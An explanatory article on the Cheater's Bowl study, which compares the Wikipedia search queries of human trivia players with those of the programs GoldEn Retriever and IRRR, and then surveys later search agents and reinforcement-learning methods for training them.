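# Cheater's Bowl: Jordan Boyd-Graber's group on how people and computers search for answers

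## Quiz bowl, search engines and the programs of 2022

Cheater's Bowl is a trivia game in which players use a search engine to answer hard questions. In *Cheater's Bowl*, He, Mao and Boyd-Graber (2022) recorded the players' queries and compared them with those of two question-answering programs.

The idea came from real cheating during the Covid pandemic, when trivia competitions moved online and some players quickly looked up the answers. Quiz cheating is older than the internet, and He and colleagues mention Charles van Doren, a contestant in the American quiz show scandals of the 1950s. Online discussions of the new cheating showed that some people enjoyed these quick searches, so the group built a game that allowed them. On a University of Maryland project page, the researchers call the habit bad for sportsmanship but a good source of data for training computers to find answers.

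Jordan Boyd-Graber, the senior author, is a professor of computer science at Maryland. He played quiz bowl, the trivia game the study is based on, at school, at Caltech and at Princeton (Carroll 2026, *Can AI and People Play Nice?*). He has spent more than a decade building QANTA, a program that plays the game. In 2015 it beat Ken Jennings, the record-holder on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, by 300 points to 165 (University of Colorado Boulder, *Quiz Bowl robot wins match with Jeopardy champ*). Boyd-Graber wrote the 2022 paper with Wanrong He, an undergraduate from Tsinghua University, and Andrew Mao, of Maryland.

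### The questions

A quiz bowl question is a series of clues to a single answer, running from hard to easy, and a player may interrupt as soon as they know it. One practice question that Carroll reprints begins with a book in which an economist describes an experiment where licensing a small garment workshop took him nearly a year. The next clues are his argument that the assets of the poor are "dead capital" and his 1986 book *The Other Path*, whose title alludes to a militant movement in his country. Only the last sentence names *The Mystery of Capital* and asks for the Peruvian economist who shares his name with a conquistador, Hernando de Soto. A player who has read de Soto can buzz at the garment workshop instead of waiting for the conquistador. The program QANTA generates a pool of guesses, then decides whether it has enough clues to interrupt.

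With a search engine, the difficulty is guessing which words the right page is likely to contain, because the first clue contains no name. Cheater's Bowl kept players near the start of each question by using only its two hardest clues.

Computer scientists use the term open-domain question answering for the general task of answering a question from a large collection of documents without being told which one holds the answer. The usual design in 2022 combined a retriever, which takes a query and returns a small set of passages, with a reader, which looks for the answer in them. Retrieval was the weaker part. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) notes that on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, programs gave exactly the right answer more than 80% of the time when they had the paragraph and less than 40% when they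 had to find it.

Some questions need more than one search because they require facts from two or more documents, and the first document points to the next. These are called multi-hop questions. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example: which novel by the author of *Armada* will Steven Spielberg film? The question does not name the author, but a search for *Armada* turns up a page that names Ernest Cline, and a search for Cline then leads to the novel.

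The standard collection of such questions was *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers saw pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote questions that required both. Most pairs came from hyperlinks, where one article mentioned the subject of the other. One worker asked for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the group's album *Apple* came out. The page on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a page about an album by Malfunkshun names Wood as the band's singer. The other pairs came from lists of similar things and gave comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. The workers wrote about 113,000 questions. In the harder of the two test settings, a program receives the question and the first paragraphs of every Wikipedia article, with no hint of which two matter. Researchers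 still use the collection. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, reports results on 500 of its questions.

Cheater's Bowl drew on both sources, quiz bowl and HotpotQA.

### Two retrievers

Players could send a query to either of two retrievers. Both returned paragraphs from Wikipedia, but they matched text in very different ways.

The older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The study ran it in ElasticSearch, a widely used search program. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, give the version in Lucene, the software library underneath ElasticSearch. For a query Q and a document D:

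score(D, Q) = sum over each word t in Q of IDF(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, L_avg is the average length, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, is large for rare words and close to zero for words like "the". The fraction grows with tf but never exceeds 1, so each further occurrence adds less. The constant k₁ sets how quickly the gains shrink, and b sets how much the formula penalizes long documents. Elastic's *Practical BM25* gives the defaults as k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. With those values, in a document of average length, one occurrence gives a word 45% of its maximum score, and ten occurrences give it 89%. Kamphuis and colleagues compared eight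 versions of the formula on three collections of news articles and found no significant difference in the quality of the results.

For Cheater's Bowl, the important part is that the score is a sum. Each query word adds its own amount, and none is required. A page that contains only one query word still gets a positive score, so adding a word to a query brings in every page that contains that word but none of the others.

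These pages can also outrank better ones. In an invented collection of six million documents of equal length, suppose a surname occurs in 60 documents and several ordinary words each occur in 60,000. One occurrence of the surname adds about 5.2 points to a page's score, and one of an ordinary word adds about 2.1. A page with three of the ordinary words therefore scores 6.3 and outranks a page that has only the surname. Real search engines often add corrections for this. One of the two programs in the study came with a setup that also scored the whole article and squared the IDF in that score, which favours rare words more strongly. By the same arithmetic, it would then take about six ordinary words to overtake the surname, and a long query easily contains that many.

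The other retriever, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), compares vectors instead of words. Two neural networks, both starting from the language model BERT, turn text into vectors of 768 numbers. One processes the passages in advance and the other processes the query when it arrives. DPR multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and returns the passages with the highest totals. Training pairs each question with one passage that answers it and many that do not, and adjusts the networks until the right passage gets the highest total. As a result, a passage can match a query without sharing its words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question asking who plays the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*. The sentence that answers it describes Sauron as a "villain", which DPR can match with "bad guy" but BM25 cannot.

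On questions that people had typed into Google, DPR's first twenty passages included an answer 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against DPR's 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues say this is probably because the people who wrote SQuAD's questions were looking at the passage and reused its words. HotpotQA's crowd workers also had the paragraphs in front of them, so I expect their questions to favour word matching somewhat too.

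### GoldEn Retriever and IRRR

The two programs in the study, GoldEn Retriever and IRRR, both search with ordinary text queries, which made it possible to compare them with people. "Cheater's Bowl" describes both with the same scheme. Each program keeps a reasoning path, which at first contains only the question. It forms a query from words in the path, sends the query to the retriever, selects one document from the results and appends that document to the path. It then forms the next query from the longer path and repeats the cycle until it gives an answer.

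GoldEn Retriever takes its query as one unbroken stretch of the path. Its developers had no record of good human queries to train it on, so they made their own examples. They knew which paragraphs held the answer to each training question, and they looked for text that the path shared with the next paragraph. For the *Armada* question, this text is the novel's title at the start and the name Ernest Cline after the first search. The method worked well for its time, retrieving both necessary paragraphs for 61% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 37% when searching with the question itself.

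The original program differs a little from the scheme above. Qi and colleagues always ran two searches and added the top five results each time. A separate component then answered from all ten paragraphs.

Some of GoldEn Retriever's queries are awkward because each must be an unbroken stretch of text. One HotpotQA question lists the three members of a band and asks for the song they released on 15 January 1999. A person who had learned that the band was Eiffel 65 would probably search for that name and the date. GoldEn Retriever cannot combine a name from a page with a date from the question, and its second query was "Gabry Ponte and released on 15 January 1999".

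IRRR (Iterative Retriever, Reader and Reranker) removes this restriction. Qi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text*, had the program select words from the path individually, so a query can skip some words but must keep the rest in order. They also set the program to include more words than it otherwise would, because this raised the chance that the right paragraph was in the results. IRRR's long queries are therefore deliberate, and reasonable for a program that can go through 150 paragraphs after each search.

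After each search, IRRR's reader tries to answer the question from the path plus each new paragraph. Each time, it scores how much more likely its best answer is than no answer. If any score passes a threshold, the program stops and gives the answer with the highest score. Otherwise, the reranker adds the paragraph that looks most useful to the path, and the program searches again, up to a fixed limit.

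In one of the developers' examples, the question is how many copies were sold of the book containing the character that the toad *Ingerophrynus gollum* is named after. IRRR first selected the wrong paragraph, one about the whole genus of toads. Its next query combined the toad's name with "book sold copies" and "J. R. R. Tolkien", and found the right toad. The query after that added "Lord of the Rings" and a stray "true" from the phrase "true toad", and led to the answer, 150 million.

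Both programs have two constraints. First, they can only use words in a query that they have already read. A player given the clue about the garment workshop might suspect Latin America and try adding "Peru", but neither program could, because the clue does not contain that word. Second, they must select something from the results even when all of them are irrelevant. They cannot discard the results and try another query from the same starting point. A program can still recover from a wrong selection, as the toad example shows, and IRRR's developers put wrong paragraphs into its training so that it would learn to do so. But the wrong paragraph stays in the path, and any of its words may appear in later queries.

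### Three queries for germanium

One of the study's quiz bowl questions asks for an element that Clemens Winkler discovered in 1886. It adds that the element goes into glass for infrared optical devices, that its oxide has had medical uses, and that its dioxide makes glass with a high index of refraction. The answer is germanium. He and colleagues list the first query from each side:

| Searcher | First query |
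|---|---|
| Player | "Clemens Winkler" |
| GoldEn Retriever | "Discovered in 1886 by Clemens Winkler" |
| IRRR | Eighteen words, from "Discovered 1886 Clemens Winkler element" to "high index refraction" |

The player's query is the shortest, as human queries in the study generally were. The player guessed that Winkler has a Wikipedia page that says what he discovered. Under BM25, only passages containing "Clemens" or "Winkler" can score above zero.

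GoldEn Retriever's query contains the same name, and "in" and "by" are so common that they hardly affect the ranking. "Discovered" and "1886" also bring up passages about other discoveries and other events of that year, but these mostly rank below any passage with the full name.

IRRR's query keeps nearly every content word of the question, including "used" three times and "glass" twice. Passages about lenses, glassmaking or other oxides can therefore score on several words without mentioning Winkler. But a passage about germanium's uses would also match much of the query, so the long version might reach the answer without going through Winkler. The paper lists the queries for this question but not their results, so the example shows a difference in approach but not which query worked best.

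Search agents have made both programs obsolete. These are language models that write their own queries, read the results and decide when to stop. An early one, WebGPT, appeared in 2021, before the study came out. It was a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to search the web and combine what it found on several pages. Search agents can use query words that appear nowhere in the question, and they can ignore pages that turn out to be useless.

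## Recording and comparing how people and programs search

To compare players with GoldEn Retriever and IRRR, Wanrong He and colleagues needed questions that were hard for both people and programs, and a single format for recording what each did.

### The game

A player saw one quiz bowl clue at first and could ask for one more. Without the easier clues, the questions were hard even for experienced trivia players. To make them hard for programs as well, the group ran a BERT-based model that searched only once and removed every question it could answer, no matter how many clues it needed. The choice of query was more likely to matter on the questions that remained. The results therefore cover only questions that one program had failed to answer, and programs may do better on trivia in general.

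The group limited players to Wikipedia because programs of this kind normally searched it too, and used the English edition as it stood in August 2020. Players could search with BM25, an older method, or DPR, a newer one, so the researchers could also see how people handled each. Clicking a result opened the whole article with the matching passage highlighted. Players could also select text and search for it, save it as evidence or submit it as the answer.

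The screen also showed players queries from GoldEn Retriever and IRRR, along with IRRR's answers. Wanrong He and colleagues wanted to know whether people and programs could help each other. This slightly complicates the comparison of queries, because a player who sees a program's query may borrow from it.

Players earned up to 100 points for a correct answer, and fewer the longer they took. The timer ran for four minutes on quiz bowl questions and three minutes on HotpotQA questions. Players lost ten points each time they asked for another clue and gained ten for each piece of evidence they saved. The points for evidence gave them a reason to mark the text they had relied on, and perhaps also text they hadn't.

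Thirty-one people from the trivia community played over a week. The group preferred them to crowd workers because they know more about the subjects, which brings them closer to expert searchers. The prizes were $130 for top players and a $25 raffle. After removing blank answers and repeat attempts, the researchers had 2,545 answers to quiz bowl questions and 315 to HotpotQA questions.

One player answered 895 questions, possibly as much as 31% of the total, and only 13 players answered forty or more. The averages for people therefore depend heavily on a few players' habits, and He and colleagues give no figures for individual players.

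### The action path

The researchers wrote each search session as an action path:

A = (q₀, E₁, q₁, E₂, …, E_k, a)

Here q₀ is the first query, E₁ is the evidence the searcher took from its results, q₁ is the next query, and so on up to the answer a.

One question asks for the home country of a 15-year-old religious leader. He spoke at Millennium '73, an event at which, according to a prediction, the Houston Astrodome would levitate. A player's path went like this:

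- q₀: "Millennium '73", copied from the question.
- E₁: a sentence from the article on the event, naming the 15-year-old guru as Prem Rawat.
- q₁: "Prem Rawat", copied from that sentence.
- E₂: a sentence from the article on Rawat, which describes his father as an Indian guru.
- a: India.

The player saved both sentences, so this path was worth 120 points, less whatever the clock had taken off.

Searches by programs fit the same format. Each E holds exactly one document for GoldEn Retriever and IRRR, while a player's E can hold several paragraphs or none.

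The path leaves out the player's reasoning, such as the step from an Indian father to India. The evidence is also approximate, because the game counted paragraphs that a player had read but not saved, and the player may not have used them. In the version of the paper submitted for review, He and colleagues say that the game automatically recorded only paragraphs that shared words with a query or the answer.

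### How long the queries were

The main measurements are these:

| | Players | GoldEn Retriever | IRRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean words per query | 2.67 | 7.03 | 12.76 |
| Standard deviation | 2.46 | 6.84 | 5.64 |
| Queries with a word from the question | 83.05% | 84.61% | 99.75% |
| Queries with a word from the evidence | 14.47% | 19.13% | 28.30% |
| Queries with a word from neither | 16.30% | 0% | 0% |
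| Nouns, as a share of query words | 67% | 42% | 51% |

IRRR's queries were nearly five times as long as the players'. The standard deviation of the players' query lengths was almost as large as the mean, which suggests many very short queries and an occasional long one, since no query can have fewer than one word. GoldEn Retriever's queries also varied in length. On a chemistry question its first query was just "Evans et al.", while on others it copied most of a clause. IRRR's queries were more consistently long.

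The game encouraged short queries because players lost points as they spent time typing. One player wrote in the survey, "I don't want to spend time typing a long query". But people write short queries without a game clock too. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite older research that puts typical human web queries at two to four words. The clock probably reinforced a habit the players already had.

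Today's search agents still write longer queries than the players did. Amani and colleagues analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and almost all the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15 words. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) came closer to the 2022 conditions in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, where they ran small open agents on HotpotQA with BM25. An agent built on a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 8.3 words per query, and a smaller one, AutoRefine, averaged 9.2.

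*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 14 million requests that agents sent to a public search service in the second half of 2025. Queries in fact-seeking sessions averaged 7.59 words, close to GoldEn Retriever's 7.03. The agents' longer queries are not clearly a mistake. The service compares vectors, as DPR does, so extra words do not affect its results the way they affect BM25's, and shorter queries would not save agents any typing.

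### Where the words came from

The three rows on word sources overlap because one query can contain words from more than one source. For a question about an element that "Evans et al." used in a catalyst, a player searched for "Evans auxiliary". "Evans" appears in the question, but "auxiliary" appears in neither the question nor the evidence, so this query counts in two rows. The players' three percentages add up to 113.82%, so between 7% and 14% of their queries mixed sources.

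Every word in the programs' queries came from the question or the evidence, so the share of queries that used both can be calculated exactly. For GoldEn Retriever it is 84.61% + 19.13% − 100%, or about 4%. For IRRR it is about 28%, which is nearly all of the queries in which it used evidence. A player might instead have searched for the new name alone, as in "Prem Rawat". GoldEn Retriever could combine words from the question and the evidence only where they were adjacent in its reasoning path.

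The programs' design guaranteed the two zeros in the table. The players' 16.30% is more informative, but it only roughly measures how much they used their own knowledge. According to He and colleagues, players mostly used outside words to narrow a search. Some reported adding a subject, such as "chemist", to a person's name. But a different spelling also counts as an outside word, and it may take no special knowledge. Picking "Clemens Winkler" out of a long clue about germanium takes some knowledge of what Wikipedia is likely to cover, yet it adds no outside word.

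A second breakdown sorts the players' queries by origin. Players copied 57% of their queries from an unbroken stretch of the question and another 10% from an unbroken stretch of the evidence. Even with its limited vocabulary, GoldEn Retriever could in principle have produced all of these, about two thirds of the total, but it lacked a good way to choose which words to copy.

Of the rest, 17% were reworded from the question, and 7% were suggestions from one of the two programs. The totals in the table seem to include these suggestions, because the categories based on the question add up to 83% only if the suggestions are counted. If so, the queries players wrote themselves probably averaged a little under 2.67 words.

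Search agents take most of their query words from what they have read, though they can also use outside words. Ning and colleagues found that 54% of the words agents added from one query to the next appeared in text the session had already retrieved. Their logs don't include the users' original requests, so the remaining words could have come from those requests or from the model's own knowledge. Amani and colleagues, who had access to the conversations, traced only a small share of query words to the model's own knowledge, although that share grew over successive rounds of searching.

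### Precision and recall

The Cheater's Bowl paper describes people as aiming for precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and the programs as aiming for recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search returns.

Their examples include a clue about a court ruling on the "heavy presumption" against prior restraint, the legal term for blocking a publication in advance. The clue asks which documents the case concerned, and the answer is the Pentagon Papers. The first queries were:

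- Player: "heavy presumption prior restraint"
- IRRR: "ruling documents Court held 'heavy presumption' against prior restraint overcome"
- GoldEn Retriever: "ruling on these documents, the Court"

IRRR's query contains all four of the player's words, but under BM25 its extra words, such as "court" and "documents", also bring in unrelated pages. That is a reasonable risk for a program, which can easily read a dozen results, but people rarely look past the first few, so they need the right page near the top.

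GoldEn Retriever's query leaves out both legal phrases, so it is imprecise and unlikely to have good recall. It is shorter than IRRR's query but much vaguer, so length alone is a poor guide to precision. Its developers trained it on HotpotQA, where questions do not usually refer to their answer as "these documents", and the unfamiliar style may have contributed to the poor query.

Nouns made up a larger share of the players' queries than of the programs', but the programs used more nouns per query because their queries were longer. Multiplying the share of nouns by query length gives about 1.8 nouns per query for players, 3 for GoldEn Retriever and 6.5 for IRRR.

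The questions also suited the players' approach. Most quiz bowl answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and each question has one right answer, so naming a likely page is often the quickest way to find it. For questions without a single right answer, such as how often to wash a car, players said they type whole sentences into Google and then read several opinions.

### Giving up on a search

People and programs both changed their queries after seeing results, but only people could discard the results. In the action path notation, a player could leave E empty and write a new query as if the last search had not happened.

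One clue describes a modern country that renegade Janissaries called *dahije* once ruled. In 1804 they massacred its elite, known as *knez*. A player first searched for "knez", and then for "Knyaz", a related word that appeared in the results. Both are common Slavic titles, and neither search pointed to a particular country. The player then searched for "dahije" and found an article containing the answer, Serbia.

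The first two queries form one search chain because the second was based on the results of the first. "Dahije" starts a new chain. GoldEn Retriever could also have copied "dahije" from the question at that point, since the question stays in its reasoning path. But the paragraphs it had selected about Slavic titles would also have stayed in that path.

IRRR ran into this problem on a question about a man who lost a presidential election in 1930 and took power in a coup later that year. The answer is Getúlio Vargas of Brazil. IRRR's first query was "lost presidential election 1930 year seized power head army backed coup", which returned nothing about Brazil. IRRR had to select a paragraph, so it took one about Olusegun Obasanjo, a president of Nigeria. Its next query added "later" and "Olusegun Obasanjo" to the first. Because the name is rare, the new query favoured pages about Nigeria even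 more strongly.

Both cases show what can happen with these designs, but He and colleagues do not count how often players abandoned a chain or how often a bad selection caused IRRR's search to go wrong. In the survey, most respondents said they refined failed queries and used several search chains. However, only 13 players replied, and they chose strategies from a list.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with search agents by giving both the same BM25 search over 800 PDF documents. People found the right document with their first query about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro. After a failed query, people usually changed strategy quickly, while agents often made small edits to the same query.

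When their first query missed the document, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, eventually found it more than 90% of the time, as people did. GPT-4.1 Nano, a much weaker model whose queries barely changed from one search to the next, did so only 12% of the time. Agents that changed their queries more tended to be more accurate, but this may simply be because stronger models are better at both.

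Search agents can ignore a bad result, but they do not always move on from a bad query. In the logs that Ning and colleagues studied, 32% of steps led to a query that was nearly the same as the one before. In fact-seeking sessions, the share rose to about 43% by the ninth step. The logs do not show whether the agent was stuck, so some of these repeats may be deliberate checks. Pezzuti and colleagues found that their small agents often went back to earlier queries, and one run continued for 186 searches.

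More searching does not make up for poor queries. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several recent agents on the same set of hard questions. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, averaged 10.6 rounds of searching per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 31.8.

### Choosing a retriever

Players sent 87% of their queries to BM25 and the rest to DPR. Familiarity was probably part of the reason, since Wikipedia's search and most others people use also match words. BM25 was also predictable. Survey respondents said that when they typed an article's name, that article came first in the results.

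This made BM25 useful for checking an answer. A player who suspected germanium, for example, could search for "germanium" and see whether the article mentioned Clemens Winkler and 1886. The Cheater's Bowl paper says that such checks helped players answer correctly, but it does not measure by how much. GoldEn Retriever and IRRR had no equivalent step.

All 13 survey respondents liked BM25, and two also liked DPR, which they said worked when they wrote in natural language. The game's version of DPR was trained on questions that people typed into Google, so a name alone was unlike most of its training examples. DPR probably worked less well for players who kept to their usual two or three words.

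One player did adapt, on a clue that mentions gemstones, one of which is "As Big as the Ritz" in a story by F. Scott Fitzgerald. The player copied twelve words into DPR, from the title phrase to the end of the sentence, and found the article on "The Diamond as Big as the Ritz". That query is about as long as IRRR's average. It also contains most of the article's title, so BM25 might well have found the page too.

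## Building a program that searches better

He and his colleagues also tested whether IRRR would answer more questions if a player did the first part of the search. They ran the program twice on the same questions, once alone and once from a point a player had reached.

### Starting IRRR from a player's search

To hand a player's search over to IRRR, the researchers cut the player's action path just after one of the queries. They gave IRRR that query, along with a reasoning path made from the question and the evidence the player had already found. IRRR then chose a document from the query's results and continued as usual.

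IRRR's path holds only one document per search, so when a player had taken several, the researchers kept one. They preferred the document the player's answer came from, then one that had supplied words for a query, then one the player had saved. Searches without evidence added nothing to the path.

The questions form three nested sets, according to how many documents a player's search could supply. For the first set, which contains all 1,122 questions, IRRR received only the player's first query. For the 462 questions in the second set, it received a query and one document, and for the 195 in the third, a query and two documents. On the question about the 15-year-old guru, for example, IRRR could start from the query "Millennium '73", or from the article on that event and the query "Prem Rawat".

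| What IRRR received | Questions | Correct alone | Correct from the player's search | Gain in points (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A query | 1,122 | 496 (44.21%) | 566 (50.45%) | 6.2 (2.1 to 10.4) |
| One document and a query | 462 | 176 (38.10%) | 196 (42.42%) | 4.3 (−2.0 to 10.6) |
| Two documents and a query | 195 | 54 (27.69%) | 74 (37.95%) | 10.3 (1.0 to 19.5) |

He and colleagues call the improvement significant but report no statistical test. The counts in the table follow from their percentages, and the intervals come from the usual formula for comparing two independent proportions:

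difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of questions. The formula doesn't account for both runs using the same questions. A question that IRRR misses on its own is probably also harder for it with help, so the true intervals are probably narrower.

A test that used this pairing would need the number of questions that one run got right and the other got wrong, which He and colleagues do not give. In the first set, the net gain of 70 questions is large enough to be significant at the usual 5% level whatever that number was. In each of the other two sets, the net gain of 20 questions would be significant only if that number was below about 100.

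The largest gain came on the third set, which has the hardest questions. IRRR alone answered 28% of them, compared with 48% of the 660 questions that appear only in the first set.

### What the players contributed

The first set gives the clearest evidence about queries, because IRRR received nothing else from the player. In the other two sets, a good document may have helped as much as the query. The researchers always dropped the evidence from a player's last search, so IRRR could receive the page behind the player's answer only if the player searched again after reading it. But players did this when they checked an answer, and then the query IRRR received may have been the answer itself.

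One question shows how the query alone could determine whether a search succeeds. It asks for the director of both the film that introduced the cheery song "High Hopes" and a film about the presidential campaign of Grant Matthews. The answer is Frank Capra.

IRRR's own first query kept 13 words, taken from both clues. The clues concern different films, so a page about either film matches only part of the query, and pages that share several ordinary words with it, such as "films", "introduced" and "song", can rank as high. IRRR selected a paragraph from an article on the cultural impact of the Beatles. As in the Vargas question, the wrong paragraph stayed in the path, and the next two queries retrieved more irrelevant pages.

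The player typed "high hopes song", and IRRR used that query to find the article on Frank Sinatra's song "High Hopes". The article mentions the film *A Hole in the Head*, which led to Capra, so the clue about Grant Matthews was unnecessary.

Other queries helped because the player already knew something relevant. The answer to one clue was first observed directly when someone dissolved "TBF" in an antimony-based superacid. The player knew to search for "George Olah", a chemist known for his work on superacids, whose name appears nowhere in the clue. IRRR found the answer, carbocations, on Olah's page.

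Few of the cases involved such shortcuts. Among the questions that IRRR answered only with a player's help, 91.48% of the first queries were copied or reworded from the question. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from choosing the right words from the question, which IRRR could in principle have done itself.

The experiment did not test a simpler remedy, such as keeping only the names in IRRR's query, which might have produced some of the same gain. The result shows that IRRR often failed because of its first query, but it does not show how much human judgement a better query requires.

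Search agents still differ greatly in the quality of their queries. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, six agents used the same retriever on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents were enough to answer each question. The agents found between 52.0% and 78.7% of these documents on average, and because they shared a retriever, the difference must come from their queries. On 366 questions, some agents found at least one marked document and others found none. Those that found any answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

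### The recommendations

He and colleagues made three recommendations for future programs:

- Adapt queries to the retriever. A program should revise a query that returns poor results, discard irrelevant documents and abandon a search chain that leads nowhere. It should also choose a suitable search engine for each query.
- Add words from general knowledge, as players did when they put "chemist" after a name.
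- Check a candidate answer by searching for it and seeing whether the results fit the question.

"Cheater's Bowl" suggests using reinforcement learning to build a program that searches better. The program tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The paper also proposes using the players' records for behaviour cloning, which trains a program to predict what a person did next.

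Later systems do several of these things, but that is weak evidence that the study influenced them. "Cheater's Bowl" itself cites earlier work on reinforcement learning for search, and research from as far back as 1999 on checking answers.

### Learning to search from rewards

Reinforcement learning became a common way to train search agents, mostly without human searches to imitate. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present *Search-R1* as an extension of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers.

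During training, their model receives a question and writes out its reasoning. Whenever it writes a query between two special markers, the system runs the search and inserts the results into the text. The model continues from there until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

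where x is the question, y is the whole session, and r is the reward. The second term penalizes the model π for drifting too far from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the updates, because the model did not write them.

In one version of the method, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours the attempts that score above their average. No one needs to label queries as good or bad. If short queries lead to the right answer more often than long ones, the model gradually writes more short queries.

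Jin and colleagues compared their method with others that give a language model search results, using seven sets of questions, including HotpotQA. They report average relative improvements of 41% for a model with seven billion parameters and 20% for one with three billion. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains a model to search without examples of reasoning steps to copy.

Search-R1 follows the proposal to use reinforcement learning but doesn't use the players' records. One practical reason may be scale, since Cheater's Bowl produced fewer than 3,000 answers, while Search-R1 trained on about 170,000 questions and needed only a reference answer for each.

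However, rewarding a model for its final answer does not guarantee that it learns to search. When Pezzuti and colleagues ran the three-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 on about 7,400 HotpotQA questions, it made fewer than 300 searches in total and answered nearly all the questions from what it had learned in training.

### Abandoning dead ends

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, added a reward for each individual search, which comes closer to the advice about dead ends. The reward is the new information a search brings, minus a penalty for repeated results:

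reward = G − P

The training system calculates G by comparing the results with the documents needed to answer the question. For each needed document, it counts only the improvement over the best match so far, then averages these improvements. P is the share of the results that an earlier search returned.

Suppose a question needs two documents, and the first search returns three passages. One matches the first document with a similarity of 0.8, and none resembles the second, so the reward is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. If the model repeats the query and gets the same passages, G is 0 and P is 1, so the reward is −1.

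Wang and colleagues also rewarded queries that shared words with reference queries generated with the language model GPT-4o, so their training included some imitation of a program rather than people.

Training a seven-billion-parameter model with the full method, rather than on the final answer alone, raised its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions, from 28.2% to 38.5%. On HotpotQA, the difference was only 0.6 points. Removing the penalty for repeated results cut accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 30.0% but hardly affected accuracy on HotpotQA. In tests with a smaller model, the penalty did little by itself but helped when combined with a reward for finding something new.

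The reward for resembling GPT-4o's queries was less clearly useful. Without it, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 38.0% to 40.4% but fell on two of the other three sets.

Agents outside these experiments still repeat themselves. In the logs that Ning and colleagues studied, the results of a near-duplicate query overlapped with those of the query before it by 78% on average. Only 9% of steps broadened the search, and agents changed the number of documents they requested in just 1.35% of sessions. The logs do not record whether the agents succeeded, so it is unclear how much this rigidity hurt their performance.

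Pezzuti and colleagues provide a small test of whether agents adapt their queries to a better retriever. They ran the same agents with BM25 alone and with a second model that reordered BM25's first 1,000 results. The agents' search habits barely changed, and in both setups they tended to alternate between a substantially new query and one they had already tried. The test is limited because both setups started from BM25's results.

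Repetition is associated with poor results. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior*, the least accurate of the six agents, gpt-oss-120b, nearly repeated its previous query in 5.0% of steps, while the most accurate, GLM 5.1, never did. On the same question, agents that repeated themselves more were also less likely to find the necessary documents. But this relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for general differences between the agents. Weak agents may repeat themselves because they have run out of ideas.

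Some chatbots pursue several lines of search at once, as players did. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries in parallel, while Claude sent one at a time and used more rounds. When the researchers gave the companies' models the same requests outside the chatbot products, only OpenAI's still searched in parallel. Whether a chatbot searches in parallel may therefore depend on the product's instructions as well as on the model.

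### Adding outside words

Language models can put any word they know into a query, so the restriction that He and colleagues criticized in GoldEn Retriever and IRRR no longer applies. In practice, agents seem to use outside knowledge only occasionally. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the words in chatbots' first queries to the earlier conversation and 30% to the user's latest message, with some words in both. Quiz bowl players had no such conversation to draw on. In later rounds, the chatbots' queries had more names, dates and places, and more of their new words came from search results.

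In the logs that Ning and colleagues studied, on average 54% of the new words in a query had already appeared in earlier results. The figure rose to 78% when an agent was narrowing its search. A query with no new words counts as zero, so exact repeats lower the average.

These figures describe where a word appeared, which may not be where the agent got it. An agent that searches for "George Olah" after reading about superacids may have remembered the name, even if a retrieved page also mentions it. The matching can also undercount what the agent took from retrieved pages, because Ning and colleagues counted only exact words and missed paraphrases. Amani and colleagues say their own method cannot perfectly separate retrieved words from remembered ones.

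### Checking answers

An agent can find a plausible answer and then interpret the other clues to fit it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior* describes a question whose answer is Idaho's state bird, the mountain bluebird. According to one clue, the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to allow a place outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, tested each candidate state against the clues and reached Idaho. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37.

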